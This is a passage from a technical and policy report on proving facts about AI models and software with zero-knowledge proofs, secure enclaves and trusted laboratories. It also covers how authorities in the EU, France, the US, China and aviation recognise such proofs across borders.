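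Both systems prove things about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because rounding makes ordinary inference hard to describe exactly. FlashProve's version chose a different top token from the original model at 7% to 9% of positions in two sets of text, and Sable's did at about 14%. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that providers do not serve these whole-number models. A provider could start serving one, as Solberg intends, and the loss of quality may be small. On two standard benchmarks, whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. But any safety tests would then have to use the whole-number version too.

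Song would instead check random samples of the provider's real calculations. At the default settings, the system is designed to catch a provider that gets at least half of the work wrong. If half the work is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss the errors is 2^−105, which is small enough even if the provider makes 2^64 attempts. A provider that skips just under half of the work is within the tolerance. Lowering the tolerance to 10% requires 6.6 times as many samples. So far, Song has proved outputs only for much smaller models, and has not yet proved that the newest version hides all the secrets.

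*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a sampling method that needs even less computation, with checks that take about 12 milliseconds. But its proofs reveal some of the model's weights.

Proofs of inference are most useful for connecting other evidence to the model that customers use. For example, if a laboratory has tested a committed model, these proofs can show that the provider is still serving it. Constantin reports that regulators could also use them to check whether a provider's chips are running approved models.

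The proof system can contain mistakes too. Anthropic proved FlashProve's protocol secure in Lean but, according to Pogorelec, does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. One of the two proof-checking programs is written in Lean. It is slow, but it agreed with the faster program on every test proof.

### Proofs of a test score

A supplier can prove a score by proving the model's answer to each question and then proving that it added up the marks correctly. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, developed a method for doing this with secret models. (A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and requires no conversation between supplier and buyer.)

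These proofs need not take prohibitively long. At FlashProve's speed, 500 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 80 minutes on one H100, and each answer needs only one token.

The supplier should commit to the model before seeing the questions, or it could train the model on them. Even a perfect score covers only the questions in the test, so the limits of sampling still apply.

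### Proofs that hidden code meets a specification

The supplier can write an ordinary proof about the pump's limiter in private, then prove in zero knowledge that a proof checker accepts it. This way, the supplier has to turn the checker's work into equations rather than the limiter's. Running the limiter on all 2^64 requests inside a zero-knowledge proof would take far too much computation.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, shows how a chain of reasoning can become a table of numbers. This table proves that 2² = 4:

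| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Result | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Relies on step | (unused) | 1 | 2 |

The equations require each step either to have exponent 0 and result 1, or to rely on another step with the same base. In the second case, the exponent must be 1 higher than the other step's, and the result must be the base times the other step's result. A table with only step 3 would have the right answer but would fail, because the step that step 3 relies on is missing. A logical proof can have the same structure, with formulas instead of powers and rules of inference instead of multiplication.

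*Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* applies this approach to proofs that a logical formula has no solution. Solvers produce such proofs when they show that no values make a verification condition false. Another system, zkPi, handles proofs written in Lean.

Long proofs, such as Claude's proofs about open-source libraries, are likely to be a problem, because checking a proof in zero knowledge takes far more computation than checking it normally. When Ron and Monperrus ran a small compiler in zero knowledge, it took almost 9,000 times as long as usual. If a proof checker slowed down as much, a one-minute check would take about six days, though a system designed for the purpose could be much faster. Proofs about small neural networks might be easier to check this way, because checking the multipliers in their certificates takes little more than multiplication and addition.

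The supplier must also prove that the formula was computed from the committed program. Otherwise it could commit to a faulty limiter and prove a formula computed from a correct one. The hospital still needs evidence, such as remote attestation, that the pump runs the committed program.

The specification and its definitions have to stay public, because a bad definition, such as a `limit` of 500, can mislead just as easily in a zero-knowledge proof. Because the hospital does not have the program, it loses one useful test, which is breaking the program on purpose to see whether the proof fails.

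### Cryptographic certificates of validity

Gabbay proposes attaching zero-knowledge proofs to the actions of AI agents. Suppose a company's agent may pay an invoice if the amount is at most 1,000 euros or a manager has approved it. Gabbay's method translates such a rule into arithmetic in which 0 means true and any positive number means false:

```
t = u                        (t − u)²
A and B                      A + B
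A or B                       A · B
a limit, such as t ≤ 1000    0 if it holds, 1 if it does not
```

If `approved` is 1 for an approved invoice and 0 otherwise, the company's rule becomes:

```
[amount ≤ 1000] · (approved − 1)²
```

For an unapproved invoice of 1,500 euros, this gives 1 · 1 = 1, so the agent cannot produce a valid proof. With approval, it gives 1 · 0 = 0.

The agent sends the proposed payment with a certificate of validity, which contains the proof and identifies the policy and the approved settings for checking the proof. The payment system checks the certificate before it pays. It doesn't need information about how the agent works, and the record of the manager's approval can stay secret.

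Each certificate covers only one action, so the payment system must require a new one every time. Applying the rule directly is often simpler, as it is with the proofs that Avni and colleagues attach to AI answers. But Gabbay's certificates are useful when some of the data is secret, because they never have to reveal it, whereas an auditor eventually sees the proofs attached to AI answers.

Gabbay gives the mathematics and a plan for building the system, but no timings. He also acknowledges that a certificate does not show that the encoded rule is the right one, or that the program that translated it has no bugs. For instance, suppose the payment system records amounts in euros, but the person who wrote the rule was thinking in cents and entered a 1,000-euro limit as 100,000. The agent could then attach a valid certificate to an unapproved payment of 90,000 euros.

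### Secure hardware and trusted laboratories

A supplier and an auditor who distrust each other could also use an enclave, a protected area of a computer. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe this procedure:

1. The enclave proves by remote attestation which software it is running.
2. The supplier sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test.
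3. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed report that links the digests of the model and the test to the score.
4. Customers later use the model inside an enclave that refuses to load one with a different digest. Each answer comes with a signed link to the audited model and its score.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. Using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU therefore multiplied the cost by about 22, and adding the enclave roughly doubled it again. They expect a version on suitable GPUs to cost as little as five times as much as normal inference.

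They tested only benchmarks, but an auditor could load a proof checker into the enclave instead. The supplier would send its secret code and the proof, and the report would show that the checker accepted the proof for that code. This would prove conformance without turning the checker into equations, although large proofs may not fit in an enclave's memory.

The buyer has to trust the hardware's maker, which is Amazon in the prototype. The parties could run the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party could rely on the report it trusts most. But that would put the secrets at greater risk, since breaking any one enclave would expose them.

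The simplest alternative is a laboratory that both sides trust with the secret code and model. It can run ordinary proof checkers, read the code, break the program on purpose, and use methods that need a model's internals. Few AI developers allow this much access. Seth and Sankarapu find that outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute can routinely test how a model behaves but not inspect its weights.

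| Method | Cost | What the buyer must trust | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | 72 to 94 times normal GPU time for FlashProve; probably high for long logical proofs | The cryptography, the checking program and the translation into equations | Very little if the system works as intended |
| Secure hardware | About twice that of the same processor without an enclave | The hardware's maker and the software in the enclave | Everything in the enclave if someone breaks its protection |
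| Trusted laboratory | An ordinary check, plus staff and security | The laboratory's skill and honesty | Everything, if an employee or intruder copies it |

Zero-knowledge systems can also leak information in less obvious ways. Song points out that if a provider sometimes fails to produce a proof, the failures can reveal something about the hidden calculation. Specialised chips may eventually make proofs faster to produce, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cautions that speeding up one part of the work does not necessarily speed up the whole.

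For the infusion pump, a laboratory is probably the best choice if the supplier and the hospital can agree on one, because the limiter's code is hardly worth stealing. An AI developer has more to lose if its weights leak, and a foreign regulator may not trust a laboratory in the developer's country. They could use an enclave if both trust the hardware's maker, or a zero-knowledge proof, which costs more but doesn't require that trust.

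## Acceptance of proofs by authorities in different countries

A foreign regulator can run a proof checker on its own computer and get the same result as the supplier, but it may have no legal power to act on that result. Authorities usually accept a certificate of conformity only if a body they recognise issued it against a standard they have adopted. If a laboratory in Brazil accepts the proof for the infusion pump, a hospital in France can repeat the check, but the Brazilian approval doesn't allow anyone to sell the pump in France.

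Seth and Sankarapu distinguish evidence that satisfies a law from evidence that an outsider can verify. A maker's own declaration may satisfy a law even though nobody outside the company can check it. A foreign proof, by contrast, is often verifiable but not legally sufficient.

### Common Criteria and the gap above level 2

The most useful precedent is Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. About 30 countries belong to a recognition arrangement, the CCRA, under which they accept one another's certificates. The standard has seven levels, which measure how closely evaluators examined a product:

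| Level | Main evidence added | Recognised across the CCRA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent tests, which need no help from the developer | Yes |
| 2 | Design information and the developer's own test results | Yes |
| 4 | Source code of all the security functions | Generally only as level 2 |
| 6 | Formal model of selected security policies | Only as level 2 |
| 7 | Formal specification and high-level design | Only as level 2 |

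The arrangement's 2014 version set the cap at level 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity office. The main exception is for products evaluated against a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements that several countries wrote together for one type of product. These profiles cannot go beyond level 4, so they do not reach the levels that require formal methods.

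A supplier could therefore build a formal model for level 6 and find that foreign authorities credit the product with only level 2. The standard also allows the supplier to add the model to a level 2 evaluation, but other countries would not have to give the model any credit. Low caps make sense for evidence that depends on an evaluator's skill, but less sense for machine-checkable proofs, the only high-level evidence that a foreign authority could recheck for itself. However, levels 6 and 7 also require the product to withstand highly capable attackers. Experts test this by trying to break in, and a program cannot recheck their work.

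Few makers seek certification that high. According to Common Criteria (2022), level 4 is probably the highest that makers can afford to add to an existing product line, and level 7 suits only products with tightly focused security functions. Practice also differs between countries. The sec-certs database *Common Criteria* lists two certificates dated June 1, 2026: an American one for Juniper's network software at level 1, valid for two years, and a French one for identity-chip software at level 4 with additions, valid for five.

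### EUCC and the French rules for proofs

Recognition goes further inside the European Union. The EU built its common scheme, the EUCC, on an older agreement among European authorities that covered smart cards and similar devices up to level 7. National schemes could not issue new certificates after February 27, 2026, and private certification bodies have taken over, according to FMV, the Swedish agency behind one of those schemes.

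The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) bars makers from certifying their own products. An accredited laboratory evaluates the product, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's findings. Both must conclude without objection. The maker must provide all relevant evidence, including source code where necessary, and promise that every product it sells is "strictly identical" to the certified one. Certificates normally last no more than five years.

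Suppliers who use formal methods face an extra obstacle. Levels 6 and 7 require the most demanding of five grades of vulnerability analysis. The EUCC allows the top two grades only for listed technologies and product types, unless the national authority approves an exception. A verified AI server would probably need an exception. It would also need a certification body that may issue certificates at the fifth grade, and not all of them may. atsec's *One year of EUCC* reports that atsec's certification body may issue them only up to the fourth.

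France has gone furthest in giving proofs official weight. ANSSI's *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria* (2021), which the French cybersecurity agency wrote with the research institute Inria, sets rules for proofs in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq:

- Developers must name the version of Coq and every outside library they use. They may not skip proof steps or switch off checks, and may add only axioms from an approved part of Coq's library.
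- If a proof assumes things about the product's surroundings, developers must give an example in which all the assumptions hold. This shows that they don't contradict one another.
- Evaluators must list the assumptions behind the main theorems, look for known bugs in that version of Coq, and run the compiled proof through a separate checker.
- If the checker finds an inconsistency, the related part of the evaluation fails.

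These resemble the precautions any careful recipient would take, but here the checker's result has an official consequence. ANSSI also keeps records of libraries that developers may use, so evaluators needn't review the libraries each time. The rules concern only a model of the product and apply only to the French scheme. To bind laboratories across the EU, they would have to become one of the EUCC's "state-of-the-art documents", which specify the methods and tools evaluators should use.

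CEA-List's *Towards the formal certification of security products* describes how proofs helped the French company Thales obtain a level 6 product certificate in 2022 and later one at level 7, the top level. Thales used Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, to generate tens of thousands of small proofs about individual lines of code.

### Aircraft approvals and the WTO

Aviation authorities recognise each other's work more selectively. Under an EU-US agreement in force since 2011, the authority in an aircraft's home country certifies the design, and the other authority validates the result. For routine changes, the EU's aviation agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rely on each other's findings with little or no technical review. They look more closely at new technology and at points where their rules differ.

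The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept the avionics software standard DO-178C and its supplement on formal methods, DO-333, for showing compliance. A proof that replaces a test in an American project can therefore do the same in a European one. This is probably the best working example of proofs accepted across a border, and it exists because both authorities adopted the same standard. A trained neural network would count as new technology, so each authority would want to examine it.

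The agreement also depends on trust. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, EASA did its own review instead of relying on the FAA's. The aircraft returned to service in Europe in January 2021, two months after the FAA cleared it. EASA could recheck a proof without trusting the FAA, but a proof might not have prevented the crashes. The software that pushed the nose down met its requirements, which allowed it to act on readings from a single faulty sensor.

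The World Trade Organization's rules are broader and weaker. Article 6 of its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to accept foreign assessments "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ from their own, as long as they are satisfied that those procedures offer equivalent assurance. A member may first ask for evidence of the foreign body's competence. The agreement doesn't cover the specifications that governments write for their own purchases, and those specifications are a major reason makers seek Common Criteria certificates.

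Formal specifications could make some questions of equivalence easier. Two countries might limit the infusion pump in different ways:

```
Country A:  at every moment, the rate is at most 50 ml/h
Country B:  in every hour, the pump delivers at most 50 ml
```

Suppose country A's rule limits a pump's rate to 50 millilitres an hour, and country B's limits the amount delivered in any hour to 50 millilitres. A pump that obeys A's rule also obeys B's, but a pump that obeys B's could break A's by running at 100 millilitres an hour for half an hour and then stopping. The supplier can therefore prove once that its pump obeys A's rule, and send country B a short additional proof that A's rule implies its own. B's authority would not have to trust A's experts on that point, but it would still have to decide whose laboratory may test the motor.

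### The AI Act's route to market

The EU AI Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the EU market, even if they are based elsewhere (Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A certificate from its home country doesn't exempt a foreign supplier from the Act's procedures.

European standards bodies write standards at the European Commission's request. A standard becomes a harmonised standard once the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, publishes a reference to it. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. A proof would give a provider this presumption only if the standard set a requirement that a proof can establish and accepted proofs as evidence. Without such a standard, a provider can still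 include a proof in its technical documentation, but has to persuade whoever assesses the system that the proof is relevant.

Who does the assessing depends on the system:

- **Most stand-alone systems**, such as software that ranks job applicants: the provider assesses itself.
- **Biometric systems**, such as face recognition: a notified body, which is an assessor designated by a government, unless the provider has followed harmonised standards and chooses to assess itself.
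- **AI inside regulated products**: the procedure in the law for that product. For the infusion pump, medical-device law generally requires a notified body.

An importer must confirm that the provider has completed the assessment, written the documentation and applied the CE mark, but it doesn't have to repeat the assessment or run a proof checker. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. Such an agreement could include component contracts and proofs. Suppliers of free open-source components are mostly exempt, so the gaps in the product's bill of materials would remain.

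The Act allows foreign laboratories to act as notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU. Without such an agreement, a provider can use a foreign laboratory's results only as supporting evidence.

In July 2026, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. Its two main reasons for the delay are that the standards were late and that the national authorities and assessment arrangements were late too. Machinery now follows a separate route, with AI requirements due in the machinery law by August 2, 2028.

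Designs first sold before August 2028 are exempt from the new assessment until they change significantly. The pump's maker needs to sell only one unit of a design before then to qualify. The exemption means makers need not rush, but it could also discourage them from improving old designs. Retraining the pump's network might count as a significant change, even if a proof shows that the limiter still works.

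### The Cyber Resilience Act

Most software in an AI system is ordinary code, and another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers its security. Makers of software and connected devices have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, and the remaining duties apply from December 11, 2027. The Act exempts medical devices and cars because they have their own rules, but it can cover a commercial compression library or the program that runs a chatbot.

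Makers may assess most products themselves. Some more sensitive products, such as operating systems, need an outside assessment unless the maker follows harmonised standards or holds a suitable certificate. Firewalls always need an outside assessment. Makers must also choose other companies' components carefully and keep a bill of materials.

A proof that a library never misuses memory would be good evidence for some of the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, but it couldn't show that the maker will repair flaws promptly, which the Act also requires. The same proof might also help under the AI Act, because under the 2026 amendments a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's corresponding cybersecurity requirements. If QIMA's *Common Criteria in 2026* is right that an EUCC certificate brings a presumption of conformity with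 the Cyber Resilience Act, a proof accepted in a French evaluation could eventually support both the certificate and compliance with the two Acts.

### The United States and China

The United States has no general federal law that requires approval of AI systems before sale, so the rules depend on the product. An infusion pump needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose 2014 guidance recommends that makers submit an assurance case. A proof about the limiter would fit well in an assurance case. The FDA also publishes a list of standards it recognises, and a maker can declare conformity with them instead of arguing each point. For the largest AI models, California requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to obtain an outside assessment.

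China relies more on assessment by the state. Companies that offer chatbots to the public generally have to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. In one test described in a 2024 technical document, the assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. This test relies on sampling and has no obvious place for a proof.

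China's national standard for evaluating IT security, GB/T 18336, follows the text of Common Criteria. But China doesn't belong to the CCRA, so China and the member countries don't recognize each other's certificates. Countries that use the same standard must also recognize the bodies that apply it before they can accept each other's certificates.

| Rules | Who accepts the evidence | What a machine-checkable proof counts for |
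|---|---|---|
| French Common Criteria rules | Laboratory and certification body | Required or optional evidence, with written rules for checking it |
| Aircraft software, EU and US | EASA and the FAA | Can replace some reviews and tests |
| AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act | Maker or outside assessor | Supporting evidence, with no special status |
| US medical devices | FDA | Supporting evidence in an assurance case |
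| Chinese public chatbots | Cyberspace Administration | No defined role |

In none of these systems is an accepted proof enough to put a product on the market.

### ARIA's change of plan

Some researchers had hoped for an international rule that would give proofs a much larger role. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started Safeguarded AI, a programme directed by David Dalrymple. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

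The programme has since dropped that route. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. It also moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building open-source tools for modelling and proof, because general AI models had improved faster than expected.

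The thesis gives no detailed reasons for its pessimism about consensus. It cites ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple. He attributes the new plan to the speed of AI progress and does not discuss international agreement. That speed may partly explain the pessimism, since negotiations take years. Governments have also changed their priorities. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes the G7's 2025 statement on AI as a turn towards benefits and away from risks. Seth and Sankarapu point to the titles of the international AI summits, whose emphasis moved from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026.

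Ammann still wants organisations to be able to rely on each other's proofs, for example when a regulator accepts a supplier's safety case or one team builds on another's verified component. A proof is useful only to parties willing to act on it. They need good reason to believe that it applies to the system they are dealing with, and sometimes they need to check it without seeing secrets. The thesis describes existing work on zero-knowledge proofs, secure hardware and supply-chain security as relevant but not yet adapted to the scale of the problem. It also raises the questions of who decides which risks a specification should permit and how the people affected can have a say. Countries could disagree about these questions even if they all trusted the same checker.

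### Upkeep, distrust and export controls

The programme ends in late 2027, and its thesis lists the maintenance, documentation and governance of its tools after that date as open questions. An official specification also needs someone responsible for maintaining it. Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025) contains 263 pages of corrections to and interpretations of the 2022 edition. Evaluators can often work around an unclear sentence until it is corrected, but a mistake in an official formula would affect every proof that relies on it. Correcting the formula could force suppliers in many countries to redo their proofs.

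The checker also changes over time. ANSSI notes that Coq's developers release a new version every six months and that their list of critical bugs is incomplete. If one country's authority accepts a version that another has rejected, the same proof will pass in only one of the two countries. The authorities would need a common list of approved versions and a way to withdraw a version quickly.

Governments may not want to depend on a foreign checker. This is easier to avoid than dependence on most other foreign software, because they can write their own small checker for the same proof format. But that doesn't help with the rest of the trusted base, as Britain's experience with the Chinese company Huawei shows. From 2010, a centre in England supervised by British officials examined the source code of Huawei's network equipment. In 2018 its oversight board reported that the centre still couldn't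 be sure the equipment was running the code it had examined, so a proof about that code might not have applied to the equipment.

In 2020, US export controls restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British experts concluded that they could no longer be confident in the security of Huawei's future equipment, and no proof about its existing equipment could have removed that uncertainty. The government therefore ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

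Export controls can prevent a supplier from sending a proof abroad. A detailed proof describes the code, so sending it to a foreign laboratory may count as exporting controlled technology. Published software is mostly exempt under American rules, which makes open-source proofs easier to share. A supplier of secret or military code may need a licence before a foreign authority can check the proof.

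### When a proved product fails

A valid proof doesn't protect a supplier from paying for harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, covers software. Broadly, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If two verified pumps connected to one patient together deliver a dangerous dose, a court can find a pump defective even though each pump's limiter did what its proof guarantees.

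The proof can still help the maker by ruling out one cause. It may also help the patient, because its list of assumptions shows what the maker knew could go wrong. If the case is too technically complex for the patient to prove a defect, a court may presume one, which the maker must then rebut.

Component contracts could help divide the blame. In the car example, the carmaker connected supplier A's sensor to a controller that assumed a smaller error than A had guaranteed. Under the directive, a component's maker can escape liability if the defect comes from the design of the larger product. Supplier A could use its contract as evidence for that defence.

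If the maker is outside the EU, an injured person can sue the importer, so importers have reason to ask the maker for insurance or a promise of compensation as well as a proof. Volunteers who publish open-source software outside any business aren't liable under the directive, but a company that builds that software into its product is.

American law varies by state, and official approval protects makers from lawsuits only in some cases. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many state lawsuits over a medical device. In 1996 it had largely denied that protection to devices that passed the FDA's lighter review, which most infusion pumps go through.

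### Assessors and small suppliers

Even where the law allows for proofs, somebody has to assess them. The European Commission reported delays in designating national authorities and assessment bodies when it proposed postponing the AI Act's duties. As a stopgap, notified bodies for other product laws may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in products covered by those laws for 18 months from July 27, 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin, so the bodies will need a proper designation by then.

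Proof checkers could save assessors some time, but people who can judge a formal specification are probably scarcer than ordinary assessors. Authorities could share the work by having one team review a common specification and publishing the result, as ANSSI does for Coq libraries.

Small suppliers gain from cheap proofs but still pay fixed costs in each market. The 2026 amendments let all small and medium-sized companies use a simpler quality system, previously open only to the very smallest, but the amendments don't cover the cost of a specification, a laboratory or a lawyer in each country. A ten-person company can send the same proof file to four authorities at almost no extra cost. But if each authority writes its own formula for the same requirement, the company may need four proofs, along with four sets of documents that no proof checker can process.
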